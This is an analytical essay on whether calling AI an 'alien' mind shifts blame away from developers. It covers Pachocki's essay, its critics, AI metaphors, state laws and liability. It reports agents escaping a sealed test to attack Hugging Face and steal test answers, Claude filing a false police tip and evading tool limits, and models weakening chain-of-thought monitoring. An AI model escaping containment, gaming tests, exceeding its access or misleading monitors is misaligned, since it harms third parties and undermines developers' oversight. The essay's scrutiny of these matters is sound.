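Apart from the title, the word "alien" appears only once, near the end, where Pachocki warns of progress "brought about by an alien intellect exceeding our own". He relies more on the idea that AI is "grown more than designed", meaning that training repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times and produces a system too complex for anyone to describe fully.

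He names no company in that sentence, or when he calls AI's growing role in its own development "a natural conclusion of sustained technological progress". But in other passages he describes choices OpenAI made. Around 2017 it sought much more computing power than it had planned to use. It now puts less effort into mathematics than it could, because it considers recursive self-improvement and automated safety research more urgent. He says it focuses on self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

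When Pachocki writes about research strategy, OpenAI is usually the subject of the sentence, but he tends to describe risks as growing by themselves. He writes that OpenAI's agents "failed to abstain" from out-of-bounds actions when they attacked another company, Hugging Face. He attributes other incidents to "a non-OpenAI model" without naming its maker. He uses "we" to mean OpenAI when he describes past decisions, but a broader group when he turns to the future and writes that "we all need to make a conscious choice".

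Pachocki's essay has "alien" in its title, but its remedy is much more specific about developers than Russell's story of a message from space. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wants the companies' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory conditions for further development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

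However, he does not say what level of safety the standards should require or when they should take effect. He also promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that is needed.

### Defence against other AI

Pachocki calls the need for defence against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Here he treats building AI as a means of defence, but when he calls for slowdowns he treats it as a source of danger. He recognizes this tension and warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness, but he does not explain how much AI development the need for defence would justify.

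Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls the argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. This criticism holds if the danger comes only from the labs that make the argument, since they could remove the danger by stopping, but not if criminals or less careful labs will have dangerous systems anyway. The phrase "other AI" covers both cases, so judging the argument requires knowing whose AI is meant and whether a rule could stop that developer too.

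### How reporters retold the essay

News reports mostly name the company that warnings leave out. Constantin (2026) names OpenAI in the headline, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, and points out that the call for a slowdown came on the same day as an OpenAI report on how fast its research was going. OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Kahn quotes the report's statement that people at OpenAI still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", which fits badly with the idea of an AI that grows by itself.

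Kahn also strengthens the comparison with aliens, paraphrasing Pachocki as saying that AI is best understood as something like an alien life form. A Chinese report from Ifeng went further with its headline, *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026), which means roughly "OpenAI's chief scientist: we have built an alien mind, and all humanity must brake". The headline names OpenAI as the builder but makes braking the responsibility of all humanity.

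A news report can name a developer prominently and still excuse it. The Chinese report names Anthropic as the company behind the other incidents, which Pachocki had not done, but it also makes OpenAI look more restrained than he did. It presents the decision about mathematics as a sacrifice, with OpenAI holding back a leap in capability to save computing power for safety research. Pachocki had also given recursive self-improvement as a reason for the decision, and he considers that the most dangerous development.

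### Engineers as gardeners

The sharpest reply was *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI must not frighten us", by the Chinese commentary account Dixian Siwei. Huxiu carried it three days after the essay. Dixian Siwei objects that the phrase "grown more than designed" turns engineers into gardeners, who have only limited responsibility for a plant because nature supplies the seed and the weather. But people write the formula that training optimizes, select the data, approve the computing budget, and decide when to stop training and when to release the model. They don't understand the structure that forms inside it.

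This list of decisions is accurate, and Pachocki would probably not dispute any of it. Pachocki and Dixian Siwei disagree about what follows from not understanding the result. Dixian Siwei says that people can control things they cannot explain. For example, nobody can trace all the causes of a financial crisis, yet nobody concludes that markets have escaped human control and stock exchanges must close. But governments make banks hold capital against losses partly because they can't predict the next crisis, so the example supports rules on developers better than it supports leaving them alone.

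Not understanding a system doesn't excuse the decision to build it. A laboratory that breeds a dangerous virus doesn't design each mutation, but it chooses to breed the virus and decides how securely to contain it. If the virus escapes, the laboratory can't excuse itself by saying that the virus grew. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments with sometimes surprising results, and the less predictable an experiment is, the more reason there is to take precautions. The growth metaphor misleads only people who conclude that, because nobody designed a behaviour, nobody decided to take the risk.

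Dixian Siwei also accuses Pachocki of claiming that AI is unknowable in principle, and cites Kant to argue that anything able to act on our world is knowable in principle. Pachocki writes only that researchers lack a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned to new situations, and that they probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Dixian Siwei prefers to say that a mature theory does not exist yet, which is almost the same.

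A better objection concerns the plan to have AI do safety research. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out while working on a task. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Dixian Siwei asks how OpenAI could then trust an automated researcher to solve the problem. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that look directly inside the model, but he presents this as research in progress.

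### Whether a slowdown favours the leader

Dixian Siwei's main political argument is that a slowdown is an "asymmetric brake" that protects the leader's position and keeps a country that is behind from ever catching up. On this view, international coordination is a barrier to entry, and whoever runs the audits controls who may compete. Dixian Siwei cites American restrictions on semiconductors as a precedent.

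Whether this is right depends on the rule. Suppose the leader's capability is 100, the follower's is 80, and each gains 10 points a year, so the follower is two years behind. If both slow to 5 points a year, the gap is still 20 points, but the follower is now four years behind. If nobody may pass 100 without meeting a safety standard, the leader has to stop first and the follower catches up in two years. Pachocki asks for both kinds of restraint, with voluntary slowdowns at first and shared standards later. Shared standards could still favour the leader if its own experts wrote them, or if only the richest companies could afford the tests.

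The American critic Bode similarly suspects, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, that AI executives scare lawmakers to get rules that the executives can write themselves and that hurt smaller or foreign rivals. The obvious safeguard is to have somebody else write the rules, so his objection is more about what the rules should contain than about whether to have them.

Dixian Siwei's reply therefore uses a developer frame to resist a slowdown. An author can insist that people make every important decision about AI and still reject limits on those decisions. Dixian Siwei does ask for openness, including open-source models and results that outsiders can verify, and points out that OpenAI has hidden its models' full chain of thought from the public since releasing o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki explains that OpenAI did this mainly so that nobody would train the models to make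 their reasoning look good, and also to stop rivals from copying them. Independent auditors with access to the hidden reasoning could partly address both concerns, but Dixian Siwei distrusts audits too.

The reply also claims that fear of AI has already done damage in the United States. It cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which about 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and reports that public opposition got at least 20 projects cancelled in the first quarter of the year. But Dixian Siwei attributes the opposition to concerns about electricity bills, water and land. If so, local residents did not need to believe that AI is an alien mind in order to constrain AI companies.

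### Fear as marketing

People have argued that frightening language helps AI companies since at least May 2023, when many of the companies' leaders signed a statement on extinction. In a newspaper column that June, *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself*, Olson argued that talk of extinction makes the technology sound powerful enough to transform a customer's business and draws attention away from rules that would soon cost the companies money.

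The rules Olson had in mind included a European Union law, about to go to a vote, that would make OpenAI disclose the copyrighted material in its training data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had threatened to pull the company out of Europe over the law, then backed down. An advocacy group was also urging the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI. A regulator can check whether a company has disclosed its training data, but cannot easily check whether it has made extinction less likely. This is the critics' best argument because it holds even if every executive who signed the statement was sincere.

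As evidence of the marketing effect, Olson cites the founders of the AI lab DeepMind, who spoke openly to investors about existential risk more than a decade earlier and raised money from them. The talk did not deter these investors, but they may have invested despite it rather than because of it.

*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) gives a clearer example of a text that leaves people out. Harari has retold a story about GPT-4 that closely follows the "system card", OpenAI's own document about the model's training and failures. The system card omits the human testers' prompts and interventions, so the model seems to have acted more independently than it did. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that a frightening one may be the best advertising available.

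The account in this case left out the testers, which made the model look more like an agent with its own plans. A reader who knew about the prompts might blame the model less and ask more about the test. But the omission does not hide OpenAI, whose name is on the document.

By 2026 the criticism had broadened. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC in May that the companies were making unsubstantiated claims of power. In her paraphrase, they tell people to worry about a machine that destroys humanity and "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". The same month, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized Senator Bernie Sanders in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* for hosting a panel on the existential threat of AI. Sanders is one of the best-known critics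 of billionaires in American politics, so his interest in extinction risk is not a sign that he has stopped thinking about corporate power.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. If she is right, a sentence such as "AI threatens humanity" has a misleading subject, whether the writer describes AI as an alien or as a product. Lawmakers face a practical version of this problem, because a law has to specify which systems it covers and who must comply.

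The computer scientist Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, accuses the labs of posing as "the reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology". He wants them to behave like ordinary consumer companies, which explain what their products are good for and say they don't intend to cause catastrophe. His criticism applies to Pachocki's remark that the current path leads to self-improvement. But a promise of good intentions helps little if the danger comes from systems that do things their makers did not intend, and a company that stopped warning the public would be harder to regulate.

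### Alien language and demands on the labs

The critics' argument is weaker if they mean that people who talk about alien minds excuse the labs from responsibility. In his essay about an alien civilization, Yudkowsky also demanded a halt to large training runs. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and called on developers to pause the training of AI systems for six months. Both demands would cost AI companies a great deal, so neither text works well as advertising for them.

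Self-interest is a more plausible explanation when the author works for a lab. Olson asked why a company would build a technology it thought had even a tiny chance of wiping out civilization. Pachocki answers that OpenAI believed only a lab at the frontier could influence how the technology turned out. Every lab can give the same reason, and if they all act on it, they end up racing each other.

The reception of Pachocki's essay shows what would make such a warning more credible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary with the same main title, praises the essay as one of the best accounts of the situation, but adds that "talk is cheap" and asks OpenAI for commitments. He points out that the decision about mathematics undermines any claim that nobody can steer AI progress, since OpenAI is steering it. He also quotes Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for recursive self-improvement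 at OpenAI. Carroll welcomed voluntary slowdowns but thought it hard to rely on every company to slow down, and called for shared standards with public evidence that companies meet them.

Some people have changed sides in the dispute. Shortly before Pachocki's essay, the philosopher Seth Lazar, who has worked largely on AI and power, wrote that sceptics like himself had been wrong about the risk of losing control of AI, though he still doubted that it would cause extinction. A person can worry about both corporate power and loss of control, which is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi finding no reliable distraction effect in their experiments.

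Opponents of regulation can also use the alien comparison. In *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse*, a response to the 2023 statement on extinction, Omaar argues that if a mere possibility justified emergency measures, governments would also have to prepare for an alien invasion. Omaar adds that governments have not stopped exploring space for fear of hostile aliens, so they should not slow down AI. The argument overlooks a difference in the evidence, since companies are openly trying to build superhuman AI and nobody has found an alien. But it shows how easily the comparison can make a warning sound like science fiction.

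### What different metaphors emphasize

In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 metaphors for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and noted what each might emphasize to policymakers. The table shows the five most relevant here.

| Metaphor | What it emphasizes, according to Maas |
|---|---|
| Alien | Inhumanity, incomprehensibility, deception |
| Black box | Opacity and loss of control, possibly at the expense of the human decisions behind the system |
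| Product | Business as usual, product safety rules |
| Foundation model | Reuse for many purposes, errors that spread to later systems, developer liability |
| Our creation, or "mind children" | Parental duties, humanity as a good or bad example |

Maas makes the critics' point about hidden human decisions in the entry for "black box", not the one for "alien". "Black box" is an ordinary technical term that doesn't sound alarmist, yet it can present a system as something nobody can understand or change. Campaigners who stop calling AI alien and talk about opaque algorithms instead may therefore still not draw attention to the developers. Of the 55 entries, only the one for foundation models, which are large models that other companies adapt, mentions developer liability by name.

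Saying that humans made AI is not enough to hold its developers responsible to the public. People who call AI "our creation" acknowledge that humans made it, but the phrase suggests a parent's duties to a child, which are owed to the AI rather than to the public. "Our" also shares those duties among everybody. A supernatural metaphor can still imply that the maker is responsible. Elon Musk said in 2014 that humanity risked "summoning a demon", which implies that whoever summons it is partly at fault.

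The product metaphor seems the most favourable to governance because it fits existing safety law. But Maas warns that a product framework may fail to address risks that arise during development, before there is anything to sell. Pachocki worries about one such risk, that AI systems will help build their successors inside a lab. A strict law for products on the market would not necessarily cover it.

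These entries are one scholar's judgements about what each metaphor suggests. *AI is Like…* does not measure how often lawmakers use these metaphors or whether the metaphors lead to different laws. *AI metaphor studies* (2025), on the blog Making Science Public, describes later attempts to classify such language. One of these, by Inie, Zukerman and Bender, distinguishes eight ways of describing AI in human terms and advises writers on how to avoid them.

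### Counting what papers and newspapers mention

The most direct evidence that writing about AI catastrophe leaves out companies comes from academic papers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 entries, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 81 after reading the abstracts and then the papers. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

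According to the review, almost none of the papers adequately addressed the economic, material and institutional conditions on which AI depends, such as investment, chips and data centres. Most treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply increase. Some described a sudden arrival in which, in the review's words, a superintelligence "bursts upon humanity and invades or overthrows it". Only one paper, by Leggett, explicitly addressed the interests and power of large technology companies. Leggett compared an AI beyond human control to the corporate economy, a machine people have already built and given the single goal of earning a return on capital.

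One paper in 81 is a striking figure, but Bareis and colleagues did not count how many papers on other AI topics discuss corporate power, so the omission may be typical of technical writing and have nothing to do with extinction. Their selection also affects the result, because they kept only papers that focus mainly on existential risk and, as they acknowledge, critical authors seem to publish in places the databases do not cover. There is also less reason to mention OpenAI in an academic paper about whether a superintelligence is possible than in a warning addressed to voters.

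The review argues that speculation about catastrophe harms efforts to regulate present dangers. Yet one of its examples is SB 1047, a California bill that was drafted with help from the Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the 2023 statement on extinction. The bill would have made companies test their models for safety and exposed them to liability, but the governor vetoed it. Critics thought it directed lawmakers towards speculative threats. But its supporters went from warning about uncontrollable AI to proposing legal duties for the companies that build it, a step that shifting blame from developers to AI should have prevented.

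Studies of newspapers show that catastrophe takes up less of the coverage than critics sometimes imply.

| Study | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles from three US newspapers, from the year before the boom in generative AI | More about current uses and effects than speculative futures |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, with over 49,000 sentences about AI | More language of danger, and more humanlike descriptions, after ChatGPT |
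| *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* | News from six countries | Particular emphasis on socioeconomic and environmental risks |

Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, also found that articles were more positive when only an AI tool's own developers or vendors talked about it. An article can therefore favour a company by quoting nobody else, even if it names the company throughout. But the sample predates ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't include the coverage of extinction warnings since then.

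In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared articles about AI from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They point out that a general reader now sees frightening descriptions of AI much more often, largely because there are many more articles about it. If a tenth of articles used such language and the number of articles grew fivefold, readers would see five times as much of it with no change in its share. The study cannot establish whether ChatGPT, the companies' publicity or something else caused the changes in language.

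*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Coverage prioritized different risks in different countries, and left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets differed in the risks they covered and in their politicized language. A warning about AI may therefore reach Americans in two versions, which could make it harder for the warning to unite them. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found continuing power struggles among governments, corporations, experts and citizens in three newspapers' coverage. The newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, both dangers that people create.

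None of these studies measured whether articles that describe AI as an alien or an invader name its developers less often than other articles about the same danger, a comparison that would settle the question about texts. Labeling an article "existential risk" does not show whom it holds responsible. Campolo and Crawford's concept of "enchanted determinism", which Horváthová (2025) uses in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, could help researchers find out. It describes talk of AI as both magical and certain to have its effects, although its designers neither fully understand nor control it. Researchers could code articles for that kind of talk, then check whom the articles present as the cause of the danger and who they say has to act.

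Even a complete count would not show what readers think, so researchers have to ask people directly. *From tools to thieves* (2025) does this by collecting the metaphors the public uses for AI. Changing the metaphor may also have a limited effect on the policies people want. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some people read that crime was a "beast" and others read that it was a "virus". Most people in both groups recommended tougher law enforcement, though those in the "beast" group were more likely to do so.

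## Laws, lawsuits and the defence that the AI acted by itself

A law has to name somebody who can obey it, and a lawsuit needs a defendant who can pay or change its conduct, whereas a metaphor can leave open who is responsible. American legislators and attorneys general have had to decide whom to regulate and whom to sue since 2023, while warnings of human extinction were widespread. If such warnings draw attention away from developers, one would expect officials to have declined to hold developers responsible or to have regulated something else.

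### From the extinction statement to state laws

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and named no company. Bareis and colleagues recount that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September.

The Center's work on California's SB 1047 was much more specific about companies. The bill would have made developers of powerful models adopt safeguards against "critical harms", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a later bill. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on firms that supplied the computing power and created a new state body to oversee the models' development. The bill's findings described AI mainly as something people might use to make weapons.

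Bareis and colleagues call the bill alarmist and quote a passage about harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". This wording comes close to presenting AI as an external threat. But the passage is about what companies must do to reduce the risk, so it combines a distant, unknown danger with a duty on named kinds of firm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by the cost and computing power of their training rather than by how risky their use was. He did not argue that AI was beyond anyone's control or that its developers were blameless, so the veto is weak evidence that people had shifted blame to AI. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by state senator Scott Wiener.

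New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Safeguards, safety tests, liability |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
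| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, pay up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

California's SB 53 comes closest to describing AI as an adversary. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and companies must report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. However, a risk counts as catastrophic only if the developer's own work on the model contributes to it. The legislature therefore described AI that behaves like an enemy while still treating that behaviour as the result of what a company did.

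SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 because most of its duties concern disclosure. The governor's veto of SB 1047 and lobbying by companies explain this at least as well as blaming the machine, the cause that a critic of the external-threat frame might suggest. Illinois then added the audits that California had left out, so the duties have not steadily weakened.

### Two proposals in Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Newsweek reported that Sanders told the Senate in early December that AI was a "national emergency".

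Scholars of international relations call this kind of argument securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. Critics of securitization often fear that the measures will fall on the wrong people, but here they would fall on the companies that build AI. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

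A second proposal caused a dispute over details that no description of the danger could settle. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators of AI models would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

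Anthropic and its critics agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe. They disagreed about who should check the developer, and about whether the developer should have to prove a model safe or the government should have to prove it dangerous. If tests of a new model give ambiguous results, the company can release it only if the burden of proof is on the government. People who are frightened of AI could support either rule without noticing this difference.

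### How the autonomy defence would work

A company that can't deny that its AI did harm might argue that the AI acted by itself. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. The defendant can sometimes avoid liability by pointing to a later, independent act that nobody could have expected. If a garage forgets to lock a customer's car and a thief deliberately drives it into a crowd, a court may well hold the thief responsible and not the garage.

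The autonomy defence would put the AI in the thief's place, as a mind with its own aims that comes between the company and the victim. The external-threat frame presents AI as such a mind. If courts accepted the defence, the frame could weaken governance even if the public still blamed the company.

Air Canada made the best-known attempt at this defence. In 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because passengers had to apply before they flew. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, in effect treating the chatbot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars. Christopher Rivers, who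 decided the case, wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

The case is weak authority, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. Rivers also had an easy question to answer, because the chatbot had made a false statement on the airline's own website. A model that breaks out of a test and attacks a stranger looks much more like an independent actor.

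### California's ban on the defence

California's AB 316, a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, ruled out the defence that the AI acted by itself. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill in June 2025, it knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 in September and was enacted on 13 October. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

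Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system" whose autonomy varies. The legislature thus accepted that an AI can be autonomous, but did not allow the people who engineered it to use that autonomy as a defence.

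In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from her office, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell said that AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". She described the AI as the actor while celebrating a law that makes companies answer for such harm. The committee's analysis quotes a principle the legislature endorsed in 2018, that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential", and then discusses chatbots, children and an airline ticket. In that analysis, at least, raising existential risk did not prevent discussion of present harms.

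The Organization for Social Media Safety, one of the bill's two sponsors, did not want to wait decades while social media companies tried out the theory that AI, "rather than the companies themselves", should bear responsibility. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who raised a similar concern about treating AI as a legal person. The organization and Duffy worried more about what companies would argue in court, where lawyers have a direct interest in shifting blame, than about what the public would conclude from warnings about AI.

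TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They said they understood its purpose but feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI had behaved. According to the California Legislature, the Senate amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence remain. A company can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. For example, it can tell a jury that no test it could have run would have shown that its model might act as it did, though it can't argue that the model chose to do so.

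A company could therefore argue that its AI is an alien mind that nobody can understand, so nobody could have foreseen what it did. But a company that has spent years warning the public that its AI might escape will find it hard to tell a court that it did not foresee the risk.

AB 316 removes the defence that the AI acted by itself, but it does less than its supporters' speeches might suggest. It creates no duty to test or audit anything. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, pointed out that it also doesn't make a victim's case any easier to prove.

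### Laws against AI personhood

Several states have addressed the autonomy defence indirectly, by denying AI legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 statute has a longer list that includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. These lists suggest that legislators were thinking about campaigns for the rights of nature at least as much as about AI companies. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, dealt only with AI. It declared AI systems nonsentient, denied them personhood and placed responsibility for harm they cause on humans and companies.

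Such laws are a precaution, since developers can be held liable without them. An employee is a person with her own mind and aims, yet her employer still has to pay for much of the harm she does at work. Personhood would become a problem if courts held an AI liable instead of the company, because a victim would then win a judgment against a defendant with no money.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

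On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. It blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but could not tell which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own. Until then, the public did not know who had made them, and officials who wanted to hold a developer to account would not have known which one to contact.

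Thirteen days later, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, all Republicans, sent Sam Altman a letter setting out what had happened. OpenAI had been testing how well an agent could hack in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, without the safeguards it uses in public products. The agent got out through a software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The agent took more than 17,000 actions, and OpenAI did not realize that its agent was responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

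The attorneys general described the agent as an active and cunning intruder. But they also wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" it, which suggests that the agent was dangerous and that the company had been in control of it. They told the company to keep 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks. A letter cannot compel a company to stop testing, but Alabama followed it with a subpoena on 21 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names the chief executive in its title.

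California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he rejects the external-threat frame. He accuses OpenAI and the press of evoking "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that Bonta told a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," and listed what OpenAI had done, from building the models to failing to contain them.

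Bonta blames OpenAI while also stressing the danger of its AI. He alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. He also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such warnings help his case because he has to show that the attack was foreseeable. He points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

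A warning of catastrophe can make its author easier to sue. This helps governance, though neither side of the debate over framing AI as alien usually mentions it. But company lawyers may decide that it is safest to publish fewer warnings, and the public would then learn less.

The suit's claims are still allegations. They rely on laws that are not specific to AI, namely the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta is asking a judge to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, order changes to OpenAI's practices and require the surrender of related profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 for each defendant.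 It might count many more, for instance one for every customer OpenAI is found to have misled, but the court-ordered changes could matter more than the fine.

In OpenAI's first public answer, its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. This is closer to the excuse that any other developer would have done the same than to the defence that the AI acted by itself. The complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

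Cohen and colleagues, who are lawyers, ask whether a company could be liable under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an autonomous agent breaks into a computer. The Act mostly covers intentional break-ins, and OpenAI presumably did not intend to attack Hugging Face. AB 316 does not resolve this because it applies to civil cases under California law. An AI's autonomy therefore remains a plausible defence to a criminal charge, where the defendant's state of mind matters most.

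KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion. He answered that people would likely call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and that it would probably be a crime. The comparison with an outside enemy suggests that the company is being treated too leniently. External-threat language can therefore help focus attention on the developer, provided that the speaker brings the comparison back to the company.

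KQED's headline said the incident had slipped past California's AI law, SB 53. One possible reason is that the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Legislators had anticipated that an AI might escape its developer's control, but they set the reporting threshold too high to cover the first well-known case.

### Claude and the Philadelphia police

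On 18 July, while Hugging Face was still trying to identify the developer of the AI that had broken into its systems, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that the sender might have information about a case. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. People had decided to let the model practise on live websites, although nobody had told it to mislead the police.

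Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups this and other cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. The report describes each category with Claude as the subject of the sentence, although Anthropic also takes responsibility in it for investigating. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

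The police directed their anger at the company. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified them on 7 October, which was 81 days after the event. The system had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did the investigation little harm, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their complaint was about how people at Anthropic supervise their tests. The 72-hour rule in New York's RAISE Act is a remedy for the same kind of problem, although a false tip might not be serious enough to fall under it.

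### Who acts in the headlines and whom officials pursue

Most headlines about the two incidents presented the AI as the one acting. An oversight letter from the Office of Rep. Casar cites Politico's "OpenAI's rogue models roamed the internet for 4 days", and Fortune ran Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). In October, the agents were also the ones acting in Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026). The full headline of Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) also describes the model as "posing as a person".

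Yet every one of these headlines also names the developer, either as the models' owner or as part of their description. In this they differ from the story of a message from space and resemble the blame experiments in which participants read about an AI with a mind, were told who had made it, and mostly still held its makers responsible.

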